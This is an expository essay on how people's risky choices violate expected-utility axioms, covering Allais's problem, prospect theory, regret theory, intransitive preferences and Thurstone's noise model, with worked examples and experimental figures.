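# Intransitive and inconsistent human choices, and what they show about expected-utility models of preference

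## What expected utility requires of choices, and three ways choices can break it

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. It describes a person choosing among gambles, each of which is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. According to the theory, the person acts as if every outcome had a numerical utility, and picks the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Economists use the theory to explain why people buy insurance and shares, and many philosophers treat it as a standard of rational choice. Companies that build language models use a closely related model when they ask people which of two answers is better and then fit a single score to the replies.

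For about seventy-five years, experimenters have been collecting choices that fit expected-utility theory badly. People who meet the same question twice often answer it differently. Some choose in a circle, taking x over y, y over z and z over x. Many switch between safer and riskier gambles in ways that the theory rules out. Researchers dispute whether such choices show that people have no utility function. The three observations bear on different parts of the theory, so treating them as one can easily lead to mistakes.

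### The axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They derived utilities from preferences, showing that anyone whose preferences obey a few conditions, called axioms, behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. The list below follows the compact version in Camerer (1989), *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, but splits his "ordering" axiom into its two parts. In the list, x ≻ y means the person prefers x to y, x ~ y means the person is indifferent between them, x ≽ y means either of these, and qx + (1−q)z is the gamble that yields x with probability q and z otherwise.

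- *Completeness.* For any x and y, either x ≻ y, or y ≻ x, or x ~ y. The person can always make up their mind, if only to call it a tie.
- *Transitivity.* If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- *Continuity.* If x ≻ y ≻ z, there is a probability q at which y ~ qx + (1−q)z. However good x is and however bad z is, some mixture of the two is exactly as good as y.
- *Independence.* x ≽ y exactly when qx + (1−q)z ≽ qy + (1−q)z, for any z and any q above zero.

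Independence is the least obvious of these axioms. Suppose you must choose x or y before a coin is tossed. You get your choice if the coin lands heads and z if it lands tails. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so independence requires you to choose as you would without the coin.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then by the representation theorem there is a function U such that x ≽ y exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y), and such that U(qx + (1−q)y) = qU(x) + (1−q)U(y). The second property is the expectation form. U is unique up to scale and origin, so a + bU, with b positive, represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

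So two utility values can be chosen freely, and the person's choices fix the rest. Moscati gives an example in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Let u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1. Someone who is indifferent between $600 for sure and a gamble with a 40% chance of $500 and a 60% chance of $1,000 has u($600) = 0.6. If the same person is also indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 20% chance of $10,000 with $500 otherwise, then u($10,000) = 5. A 12% chance of $10,000 with $500 otherwise therefore has expected utility 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, so if the theory is correct, this person must be indifferent between that gamble and $600 for sure. That prediction could fail, and in 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed this kind of check as a test of the theory.

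### What each failure costs

No utility function can represent a true cycle of preference. If x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x, the function would need u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. This argument does not depend on probabilities or expectations. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, therefore call transitivity necessary even for ordinal utility theory, in which the numbers only rank the options.

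Philosophers also argue that cyclic preferences are bad for the person who has them. Someone who holds z and has the preferences just described would pay a cent to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z. They would then hold z again, three cents poorer. This "money pump" is an argument that people ought not to have cyclic preferences, but it isn't evidence that they don't have them. Someone who foresees the whole sequence can also refuse the first trade.

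A failure of independence does much less damage to the model than a failure of ordering. Ordering, together with a suitable continuity condition, still yields a scale on which the better gamble has the higher number, but a gamble's number need no longer be the average of its outcomes' numbers. Camerer's diagrams show the difference. Each diagram fixes a low, a middle and a high prize, and plots gambles by their chance of the low prize (across) and of the high prize (up). Lines connect gambles that the person finds equally good. For an expected-utility maximiser these lines are straight and parallel, with slope [u(middle) − u(low)] / [u(high) − u(middle)]. If someone breaks independence but keeps the other axioms, the lines may bend or fan out, but they do not cross, so each can still have its own number. If they cross inside the diagram, transitivity has failed and no scale can represent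 the person's preferences.

A single utility function also cannot represent incomplete preferences, because it assigns every gamble a number and any two numbers can be ranked. The usual experiments can hardly detect incompleteness, though, because they force people to pick one of two gambles.

### How often people change their answer

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee expected people's choices to waver and designed their experiment around it. In 1949 they recruited ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) report in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* that fourteen of them finished the experiment, which lasted about four months. At each session a subject received a dollar to play with. A card showed a hand of poker dice and a sum of money. The subject could decline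 the bet or roll five dice, winning the sum if the roll beat the hand and losing five cents otherwise.

Mosteller and Nogee made the same offers many times and recorded how often each person accepted. If a person accepted an offer half the time, they treated that person as indifferent to it. With u(0) = 0 and u(−5¢) = −1, the prize has a utility of p/(1−p) for a person who is indifferent to a bet that loses 5¢ with probability p and otherwise wins the prize. Davidson and colleagues objected that this procedure assigns numbers without showing that they behave as the theorem requires. Showing this would take further predictions, and those that Mosteller and Nogee tried were inconclusive.

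The design did produce the choice probability, which most later work depends on. P(x,y) is how often a person chooses x when offered x and y. If the person must choose one of them, P(x,y) + P(y,x) = 1.

Camerer measured wavering more simply, by giving MBA students at the Wharton School 12 pairs of gambles and then repeating one of the pairs. Of 348 students, 31.6% switched their choice. Choosing at random would have produced a rate of 50%, and Camerer called his figure "distressingly close" to that. He cites a rate of 26.5% from a similar experiment by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. Playing for real money made no difference to the rate, but students switched less often when the repeat came sooner. The rate was 24.1% when at most three other pairs came in between and 13.3% when the repeat came immediately, although that last group had only 30 students.

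More recent experiments, with many more repetitions, give somewhat lower rates. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had 155 people choose between the gambles in each of 47 pairs four times. Across all comparisons between two repetitions of the same pair, people's answers differed 19.3% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people saw 72 pairs twelve times over three days in one week, and their answers differed 24.0% of the time. Spicer and colleagues suspected that the shuffled order of questions might be responsible, since a gamble can look better or worse depending on the one before it. When they repeated some blocks in exactly the same order, people changed their answers just as often.

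People's choices became steadier with practice. In the first experiment, people also increasingly chose the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome over the one with the higher average payoff. This shift is compatible with expected utility, which allows for risk aversion, and the fit of an expected-utility rule did not reliably improve or worsen. The shift is still a reason not to assume that steadier choices are better by some outside standard.

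The same rate of changed answers could also come from quite different groups of people. If every student took their favoured gamble 80% of the time, a student's two answers to the same question would differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, which is about what Camerer found. But the rate would be about the same if 63% of the students had no preference and picked at random while the rest always gave the same answer.

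### What wavering does to the other evidence

Wavering on this scale produces cycles by itself. Suppose a person firmly ranks x above y above z but slips on each question independently with probability e. Their choices form a cycle if they slip only on x against z, or if they slip on both of the other questions but not on that one. The probabilities of these two cases add up to e(1−e), which is 16% when e is 20%. Choosing by coin toss gives 25%. So a count of cycles alone is weak evidence on whether anybody's preferences are cyclic.

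Random switching also produces apparent violations of independence, but the direction of the violations can help show whether they are merely random. Independence implies that a mixture of two gambles can be neither better than both nor worse than both. Camerer used this to construct sets of pairs in which anyone who takes the safer gamble in one pair must take the safer gamble in the other. For one such set, with prizes up to $25,000, 83% of 58 students complied. The 17% who did not are barely more than the 13.3% who switched when a choice was immediately repeated, so the violation rate is almost no evidence against independence. Random slips should have split about evenly between the two directions, but 14% of the students went from safer to riskier and only 3% went the other way. This is weak evidence on its own, because it amounts to roughly eight people against two. However, Camerer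 found such imbalances in general across his pairs, and they ran in opposite directions for gains and losses. Simple slips around an expected-utility ranking do not obviously explain that pattern.

### Why the axioms need a theory of the variation

The axioms concern ≻, a relation that either holds or does not, and they do not mention P(x,y), the probability of choosing x over y. Read literally, they imply that someone who prefers x to y always chooses x, so P(x,y) is 1 or 0 except in ties, and a couple of reversals on a question where the person is not indifferent would refute the theory. Hardly anyone wants to test it that way, but any less strict test needs an assumption about why a person's choices vary, which the axioms do not supply.

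Mosteller and Nogee assumed that a person picks the option with the larger expected utility more than half the time, as Becker, DeGroot and Marschak point out in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964). In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), Chris Orme and John Hey fitted expected utility and several rival theories to people's answers to 100 pairwise questions, given on two separate occasions. None of the theories allowed for error, so Orme and Hey too had to add some.

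Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, call the general problem Luce's challenge, after the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce. The challenge is to turn the axiom into a model of choice probabilities, then test that model with statistics suited to it. They show why the first step matters with the example of a student's adviser who repeatedly chooses between two of three meeting places. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches next to a different one on each of three days, so her ranking on any given day is transitive. But when the days are pooled, with 30 choices for each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times, which looks like a cycle.

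Another student, Bob, has an adviser who looks more sensible. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. Yet no set of changing rankings could produce those figures. Each of the first two preferences is absent at most 10% of the time, so both are present at least 80% of the time. Whenever both are present, the alumni centre must rank above the coffee shop, so the adviser would have to choose it over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, not 70%.

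Whether an adviser counts as intransitive depends on why we assume their choices vary. If people have one fixed ranking and sometimes choose against it by mistake, the majority choice reveals the ranking, and Jim's adviser is intransitive while Bob's is not. If people make no mistakes but their ranking changes from one occasion to the next, Bob's adviser is intransitive and Jim's is not.

Three people who are each consistent can produce the same table. Suppose each ranks the places as the adviser does on a different one of her three teaching days, and answers every question once. Two out of three then prefer the alumni centre to the library, two out of three the library to the coffee shop, and two out of three the coffee shop to the alumni centre. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by Regenwetter and his co-authors, notes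 that one person answering many times and many people answering once produce data of the same form. Only the study's design distinguishes the two cases. Camerer warns that reading pooled choices as one person's preferences requires assuming that everyone has the same tastes apart from random deviations.

Researchers explain the gap between the axioms and people's choices in three main ways. Some hold that people have definite preferences of a different kind from those the axioms describe. They see systematic violations as the best evidence of what those preferences are like, and the most famous violations occur in choice problems devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Others hold that each person has a stable utility but that choices reflect it with random error, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone's 1927 work on comparing sensations. Still others hold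 that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind.

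## The view that people have preferences of a different kind

The argument that the violations reflect people's actual preferences is based on their pattern. Most people who violate independence do so in the same direction, whether the prizes are money or holidays, which suggests that they are following some other rule.

The proposed rules differ in how much of expected utility they give up. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, drops independence but still gives each gamble a number, so preferences stay transitive. Other theories let a person's view of a gamble depend on the alternatives, so preferences can violate transitivity as well as independence.

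### Allais's problem

In 1952 Maurice Allais devised two choices with very large prizes, in French francs.

| | Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | – | 100% | – |
| | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second choice | C | – | 11% | 89% |
| | D | 10% | – | 90% |

Allais claimed that very prudent people choose A and then D. No utility function allows that pair of choices. Writing the prizes in millions, a preference for A over B requires

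u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

and taking 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

A preference for D over C requires

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The two results contradict each other. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of u, so the contradiction remains even if the person is extremely averse to risk.

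The algebra shows a conflict with expected utility as a whole. To see that the conflict is with independence in particular, let L be a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Option B is then an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of 100 million, and D is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing. A and C have the same structure, with 100 million in place of L. Within each choice, both options share the 89% part, which is why economists call this a common-consequence problem. Independence implies that the shared part cannot affect the choice, so anyone who prefers 100 million to L must choose A and C, and anyone who prefers L must choose B and D.

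Mongin (2018) points out in *The Allais Paradox* that this last step assumes a gamble whose prize is another gamble is the same as a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. A person could in principle keep independence and reject that assumption. Allais seems to have accepted it, since he remarked that some of the people who choose A and D know the probability calculus.

Mongin also disputes the usual reading of the problem as a prediction about how people behave. Allais presented it around the time of a 1952 conference in Paris, where he argued against the Americans Leonard Savage and Paul Samuelson, and he was concerned with what he called the "rational man", not the "real man". On Mongin's account, Allais was less interested in whether a given choice was rational than in whether the person making it was. Following hints in Allais, Mongin proposes that experimenters first identify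 rational people by asking them for their reasons, and then see which rules those people endorse. Decision theorists did not generally treat the problem as an empirical refutation until the late 1970s. Because a common choice can still be a mistake, counting how many people choose A and D gives some evidence that they prefer those options, but none that a clear-headed person would go on preferring them.

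### The same switch with smaller sums

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, found the same pattern as Allais using sums that their respondents could picture, which suggests that his result was not due only to people's inexperience of choosing between fortunes. The respondents were mostly Israeli students and university staff. Their choices were hypothetical and the sums were in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. In the first problem, 82% of 72 people preferred 2,400 for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Of the respondents, 61% made both majority choices.

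Their simplest demonstration is a common-ratio problem, which also goes back to Allais. They put both of the following choices to 95 people.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3,000 for sure (80% chose it) | 80% chance of 4,000 (20%) |
| Second choice | 25% chance of 3,000 (35%) | 20% chance of 4,000 (65%) |

The second choice is the first with both winning probabilities divided by four. With u(0) set to 0, preferring the sure 3,000 requires u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Preferring the riskier option in the second choice requires 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), the opposite inequality. Dividing both probabilities by four divides both expected utilities by four, so it cannot change which is larger.

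The wavering described earlier does not easily produce this result. Suppose everyone has an expected-utility ranking but mistakenly chooses the less preferred option at some fixed rate, below one half, whichever option they prefer. These mistakes would shrink a majority but could not reverse it, and here the majority reversed. More complicated kinds of noise might explain the switch, but anyone who proposes that explanation would need to show that they do.

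Kahneman and Tversky found the switch in other settings too. Most people (78%) preferred a certain one-week tour of England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy, but 67% preferred a 5% chance of the longer tour to a 10% chance of the shorter one. The switch also occurred when neither option was certain. When people chose between a 90% chance of winning 3,000 and a 45% chance of winning 6,000, 86% chose the 3,000 gamble. When the probabilities were 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% chose the 6,000 gamble.

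With losses, the preferences reversed. Faced with a sure loss of 3,000 or an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% took the gamble. When both probabilities were divided by four, 58% preferred a 25% chance of losing 3,000 to a 20% chance of losing 4,000. A liking for high averages and a dislike of spread can't explain the first choice, because almost everyone rejected the sure loss even though it had the smaller average loss (3,000 against 3,200) and no spread.

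Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine an insurance policy that was barely worth its price, then offered them a variant at half the premium. If damage occurred, there was a 50% chance that the student would pay the other half and receive full cover, and a 50% chance that the insurer would refund the premium and cover nothing. Under expected utility with diminishing marginal utility of money, the variant is better than the original, because paying the first half of the premium reduces utility less than paying the second. But 80% of the students turned it down. They seemed to place a special value on eliminating a risk entirely, as people do when they take a sure 3,000.

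### Prospect theory

Prospect theory explains these choices by assuming that people weight probabilities unevenly. It also measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the person's current position, whereas standard applications of expected utility use total wealth. The version in common use is cumulative prospect theory, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They had 25 graduate students compare gambles with series of sure amounts over three sessions, and fitted the following functions to each student's choices. The numbers in the functions are medians across the students.

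The value of a gain x is v(x) = x^0.88. The value of a loss of the same size is −2.25 times that.

The weight of a probability p of a gain is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1−p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

For losses, γ is 0.69. If γ were 1, w(p) would equal p, and for gambles that involve only gains the theory would reduce to expected utility with v as the utility function. At 0.61, the value for gains, the curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flat in between. A 1% chance has a weight of 0.055, and a 99% chance has a weight of 0.912. Reducing the probability of a prize from 100% to 99% therefore lowers the gamble's value by almost 9%.

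A gamble with one prize x, won with probability p, has total value w(p)v(x). If there are several possible gains, the best, with probability p, has weight w(p), the next best, with probability q, has weight w(p+q) − w(p), and so on. This step is why the theory is called "cumulative". The 1979 version transformed each probability separately, which could rank a gamble above another that was better in every respect, so Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people discard such inferior gambles beforehand.

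In the common-ratio problem, only the ratio v(3,000)/v(4,000) = 0.75^0.88 = 0.776 matters, so we can set v(4,000) = 1. The weights are w(0.8) = 0.607, w(0.25) = 0.291 and w(0.2) = 0.261.

| | Value of the 3,000 option | Value of the 4,000 option |
|---|---|---|
| Sure against 80% | 1 × 0.776 = 0.776 | 0.607 × 1 = 0.607 |
| 25% against 20% | 0.291 × 0.776 = 0.226 | 0.261 × 1 = 0.261 |

The 3,000 option has the higher value in the first comparison and the lower value in the second, which matches most respondents' choices. Lowering the probability from certainty to 80% reduces the weight by 39%, whereas lowering it from 25% to 20% reduces the weight by only about 10%. Under expected utility, both steps reduce it by exactly a fifth. The preferences remain transitive because each gamble's value depends only on its own prizes and probabilities.

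The parameters came from different people answering different questions, so the match is more than a fit after the fact, although Tversky and Kahneman chose the form of w with switches like this in mind. The same parameters also reproduce the 1979 version of Allais's problem, but not Allais's own version. With v(500 million) set to 1, the sure 100 million has a value of 0.243 and option B has a value of 0.362, so a person with the median parameters would choose B. The mismatch comes from the value function, because the weights yield Allais's pair of choices whenever the value of 100 million is between about 0.68 and 0.95 times that of 500 million. A ratio in that range is plausible for sums this large, but a power function fitted to prizes of at most $400 gives 0.24. Prospect theory can therefore accommodate Allais's problem, but not with one set of parameters for all stakes.

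Tversky and Kahneman found these patterns in individual students as well as in averages. With gains of at least 50% probability, all 25 students mostly avoided risk, and with losses of at least 50% probability, all 25 mostly sought it. With probabilities of 10% or less, both tendencies reversed for most of them, and 22 of the 25 showed the whole fourfold pattern. Individual answers were still noisy. The amounts that students gave for the same gamble in different sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55 across students.

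A more serious problem for the theory comes from choices where one gamble is plainly better. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, describe the following pair:

- a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12
- an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12

The first gamble stochastically dominates the second, meaning that its chance of winning at least a given sum is never lower and for some sums is higher. Yet in experiments with pairs built this way, about 70% of undergraduates chose the worse gamble. Cumulative prospect theory rules out this choice for any value function and any weighting function. When the experimenters split both gambles into four lines to make the comparison easy to see, only about 10% chose the worse one.

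In Michael Birnbaum's rival model, splitting a good outcome into two lines adds to its weight. Each gamble still has its own number, so this model too keeps preferences transitive. But these choices are awkward for anyone who treats violations as settled preferences. Most people's choices change when the experimenter splits the lines, even though the same gamble is still the better one. In the 2016 experiments the violations also became much rarer as people worked through more problems, whereas a real preference for the worse gamble should presumably have lasted.

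### Comparing attributes instead of options

In prospect theory, as in expected utility, a person evaluates each option separately and then compares the results. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, thought that people often compare the options on one attribute at a time instead, and then combine the comparisons. This can lead to a cycle of preferences even when each step is sensible.

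His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. The employer therefore picks the higher-scoring of two applicants only if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. With made-up numbers, the applicants might be:

| Applicant | Intelligence score | Years of experience |
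|---|---|---|
| x | 120 | 6 |
| y | 123 | 4 |
| z | 126 | 2 |

The scores of x and y differ by only 3 points, so the employer picks x, who has more experience. The scores of y and z also differ by 3, so the employer picks y for the same reason. But the scores of x and z differ by 6, so the employer picks z, who scored higher. The employer therefore picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. If the employer fills the post by comparing two applicants and then comparing the winner with the third, any of the three can get it, depending on which two are compared first.

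This rule is a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that one attribute takes priority over the other, as the first letter does in a dictionary, and "semiorder" refers to the threshold below which differences don't count. Tversky thought that people use such rules outside the laboratory. For example, a car buyer intends to buy the basic model for $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, which seems a small difference. The buyer then considers a radio for $47, power brakes for $64 and other extras, each of which seems worth its price, until the car costs $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the basic model, because $504 is too much for all the extras together. Tversky built a set of gambles with the same structure and reported that several Harvard students chose among them in cycles, though later researchers disputed his statistics.

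A semiorder ignores information, which might suggest that cycles arise only when people are lazy. Tversky showed that they can arise even when people take everything into account. In his *additive difference model*, a person prefers x to y, or is indifferent, exactly when

φ₁[u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)] + … + φₙ[uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)] ≥ 0.

Here xᵢ is x's level on attribute i, and uᵢ measures how good that level is. The function φᵢ converts a difference on attribute i into an advantage or disadvantage. It increases with the difference, and reversing the difference reverses its sign.

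If every φᵢ is linear, so that twice the difference always counts twice as much, the terms can be regrouped into one total for x and one for y. Each option then has a score, and preferences are transitive. Tversky proved how far this extends:

- With three or more attributes, preferences are always transitive only if every φᵢ is linear.
- With two attributes, they are transitive only if φ₁ and φ₂ are the same function up to a change of unit, that is, φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t.
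- With one attribute, they are always transitive.

Two attributes are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose an employer counts an advantage in intelligence as the square of the difference, and an advantage in experience as the difference itself. Let applicants x, y and z have intelligence 1, 2 and 3, and experience 3, 1.5 and 0. Compared with x, y gains 1² = 1 for intelligence and loses 1.5 for experience, so the employer prefers x to y. The differences between y and z are the same, so the employer prefers y to z. But z gains 2² = 4 over x for intelligence and loses only 3 for experience, so the employer prefers z to x. The employer takes every difference into account, but the preferences still form a cycle because doubling a gap in intelligence quadruples its importance, while doubling a gap in experience only doubles it.

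The theorem makes intransitivity less surprising. If people compare options attribute by attribute, their choices will be transitive only by coincidence or under strict proportionality, and there is no obvious reason to expect either. Tversky also gave reasons to think people would choose this way. It is easier to compare two intelligence scores than to say how much intelligence and experience are worth together, and differences of about the same size can be cancelled against each other. He also expected people's method of comparison to depend on how information is displayed. Voters will tend to compare two politicians issue by issue if they debate one issue at a time, but separate speeches encourage an overall judgment of each.

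It is less clear that a cycle produced in this way reveals what the person really prefers. Tversky described the semiorder as an approximation that could come very close to a person's "true preference", and said he had designed his experiments to exploit its weaknesses. On that description, the person may well have an underlying transitive preference that the approximation usually matches. Kahneman and Tversky later explained the cycles similarly in prospect theory, as the result of people discarding small differences before they evaluate the options.

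That explanation works only if people discard small differences. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues compared a threshold model with a version of the additive difference model, using Tversky's data and four replications of his gambling experiment. For about a fifth of participants, the additive difference model fitted significantly better and had stronger statistical support. These people seem to have weighed all the differences against each other. If so, prospect theory is wrong about how they evaluate gambles, and the problem goes beyond how they simplify the gambles beforehand. They were a minority, though, and all five studies used gambles that Tversky had designed to produce cycles.

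### Regret

People also have reason to compare options if they expect to look back on their choice. If you turn down 100 million francs for Allais's gamble B and win nothing, you know exactly what you gave up. If you choose D over C and win nothing, you would probably have won nothing anyway. David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), argued that expected utility may appear to fail because money doesn't fully describe the outcomes, since people will give up some money to avoid regret.

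The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden made regret part of a theory of choice. In a simple version, a person compares two actions separately in each state of the world, adds up the advantages and disadvantages weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the action with the net advantage. The key assumption is that large differences count more than proportionately, so missing out on $20 is more than twice as bad as missing out on $10. Three bets on the roll of a die provide an example.

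| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Each bet gives an equal chance of $10, $20 and $30, so the bets are equally good under both expected utility and prospect theory. Under regret theory, preferences among them form a cycle. Bet A is $10 worse than B in two of the columns and $20 better in the third. If each difference is measured in units of $10 and squared, but keeps its sign, A scores −1 − 1 + 4 = 2 against B, so the person chooses A. By the same arithmetic, the person chooses B over C and C over A.

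Regret theory predicts the direction of this cycle, because in every pair the person takes the bet with one large advantage over the bet with two small ones. If people had the opposite attitude, and large differences counted less than proportionately, they would choose B over A, C over B and A over C. An experimenter can therefore test regret theory by checking whether cycles run mainly in the predicted direction, since random slips should not favor either direction.

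Loomes and Sugden argued that a person who chooses like this need not be vulnerable to a money pump, because choices from pairs do not determine what the person would choose from all three options. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), they extended the theory to larger sets of options and showed that, under this extension, someone with cyclic pairwise preferences neither trades in circles forever nor goes bankrupt. This weakens the money pump as a reason for thinking that nobody could really have such preferences.

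The evidence is less favorable to regret theory. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices, with payoffs that depended on how the Dow Jones index would change by the next day's close. The first was between a guaranteed $25,000 and a bet that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The second choice was the same, except that both options paid nothing if the change was below 30. In the first choice 68% took the safer option, in the second 77% took the riskier one, and 53% did both.

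This is Allais's pattern, but regret cannot explain it. If the change is below 30, the two options pay the same as each other in both choices, so there is nothing to regret. In the other two ranges, the payoffs are identical across the two choices. A person who adds up regrets state by state must therefore take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Birnbaum and colleagues also report that the violations of transitivity that regret theory predicts did not appear in experiments designed to find them. They report similar evidence against lexicographic semiorders. Few people's choices matched the predicted cycles, and other experiments found systematic violations of properties that the whole family of semiorders implies.

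Bell's suggestion raises the separate question of what counts as a violation. If winning nothing after refusing a certain fortune is worse than simply winning nothing, the two u(0) terms in the algebra of Allais's problem stand for the utilities of different outcomes. The contradiction then disappears, and someone who chooses A and D may be maximising expected utility. But an outcome's utility now depends on what the person turned down, so nobody can work out the value of a gamble without knowing the alternative. And unless there is some independent way to tell which feelings belong in the description of an outcome, the theorist can explain away any choice.

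### Ten thousand choice problems

Most of these theories grew out of a small number of specially designed questions, and each explains the answers to its own questions well. To test theories more broadly, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They paid participants according to one of their choices, picked at random. They then expressed whole classes of theory as neural networks. The network for expected utility, for example, could learn any utility function but had to multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results. This let them test expected utility without first guessing the shape of the utility function.

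Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on about 9,000 problems and tested them on the remaining thousand or so. One of their measures was how often a network correctly predicted which gamble the majority would choose.

| Class of theory | What the network could learn | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | any utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | any utility and probability-weighting functions | 82.33% |
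| Context-dependent | any function of both gambles together | 84.81% |

Between prospect theory and the context-dependent class, they fitted a class in which each gamble has its own value, which the network can compute in any way from that gamble's prizes and probabilities. Measured by prediction error, this class improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other, and most of that gain came from the other gamble's prizes rather than its probabilities.

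Peterson and colleagues then proposed a model that was easier to interpret, the "mixture of theories". In it, people have two utility functions and two probability-weighting functions and blend them according to the pair of gambles they face. One of the utility functions penalises losses heavily, and one of the weighting functions overweights small probabilities, much as in the classic theories. This model predicted 84.15% of majority choices, almost as many as the unrestricted network. When they adjusted it to individual participants, it also did somewhat better than a standard form of prospect theory, with a mean squared error of 0.058 against 0.063.

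These results count against the idea that people assign each gamble a fixed value and choose between the values with a constant amount of noise. They count less clearly against fixed values themselves. In the simpler networks, only the difference between two gambles' values affects how often people choose one over the other. The simpler theories did particularly badly when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Almost anyone can see which to choose in such a case, even if the two are worth nearly the same. Part of what looks like a change in value might therefore be a change in how easy the comparison is, which a defender of stable utilities could readily accept.

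A freely fitted expected-utility rule already picks the majority's choice about four times in five, and the best network adds 3.4 percentage points. That is a small improvement for roughly predicting what people will choose. It matters more for explaining their choices, because it comes from dropping the assumption that each gamble has a value independent of the alternative. Dropping that assumption makes cycles possible but does not show that they occur. A context-dependent rule can still be transitive, and to find a cycle an experimenter has to offer the same person all three pairs from a set of three gambles.

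## The view that choices are noisy readings of a stable utility

Random errors can lead someone with a fixed ranking to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. One explanation of these errors is that each option has a stable value for a person, but their impression of that value varies a little each time they choose.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The idea comes from the study of perception. Someone who repeatedly compares two nearly equal weights will not always call the same one heavier. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained this by assuming that the impression an object makes fluctuates from one occasion to the next. He declined to say whether the underlying process was psychical, neural or chemical, because the law did not depend on it. He applied the law to weights, the excellence of handwriting and children's drawings, and in *An Experimental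 Study of Nationality Preferences* he extended it to preferences among nationalities.

Suppose a person's impression of option x is a draw from a normal distribution with mean u(x) and standard deviation σₓ, and their impression of y is a draw from another normal distribution with mean u(y) and standard deviation σᵧ. The person chooses the option with the higher draw. The difference between the two draws also has a normal distribution, with mean u(x) − u(y) and standard deviation

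d(x,y) = √(σₓ² + σᵧ² − 2rσₓσᵧ),

where r is the correlation between the two draws. The person chooses x when this difference is above zero, so

P(x,y) = Φ([u(x) − u(y)] / d(x,y)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Thurstone wrote the formula the other way round, to get from choices to values. Let t(x,y) be the number for which Φ(t) equals P(x,y), so that it is 0 if the person chooses x half the time and about 1 if they choose x 84% of the time. Then

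u(x) − u(y) = t(x,y) · d(x,y).

The correlation r accounts for impressions that influence each other or have a common cause. It is positive when, for example, a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both handwriting specimens, but it may be negative if one unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse. A positive correlation makes choices more consistent, because fluctuations that affect both options cancel out when the judge compares them.

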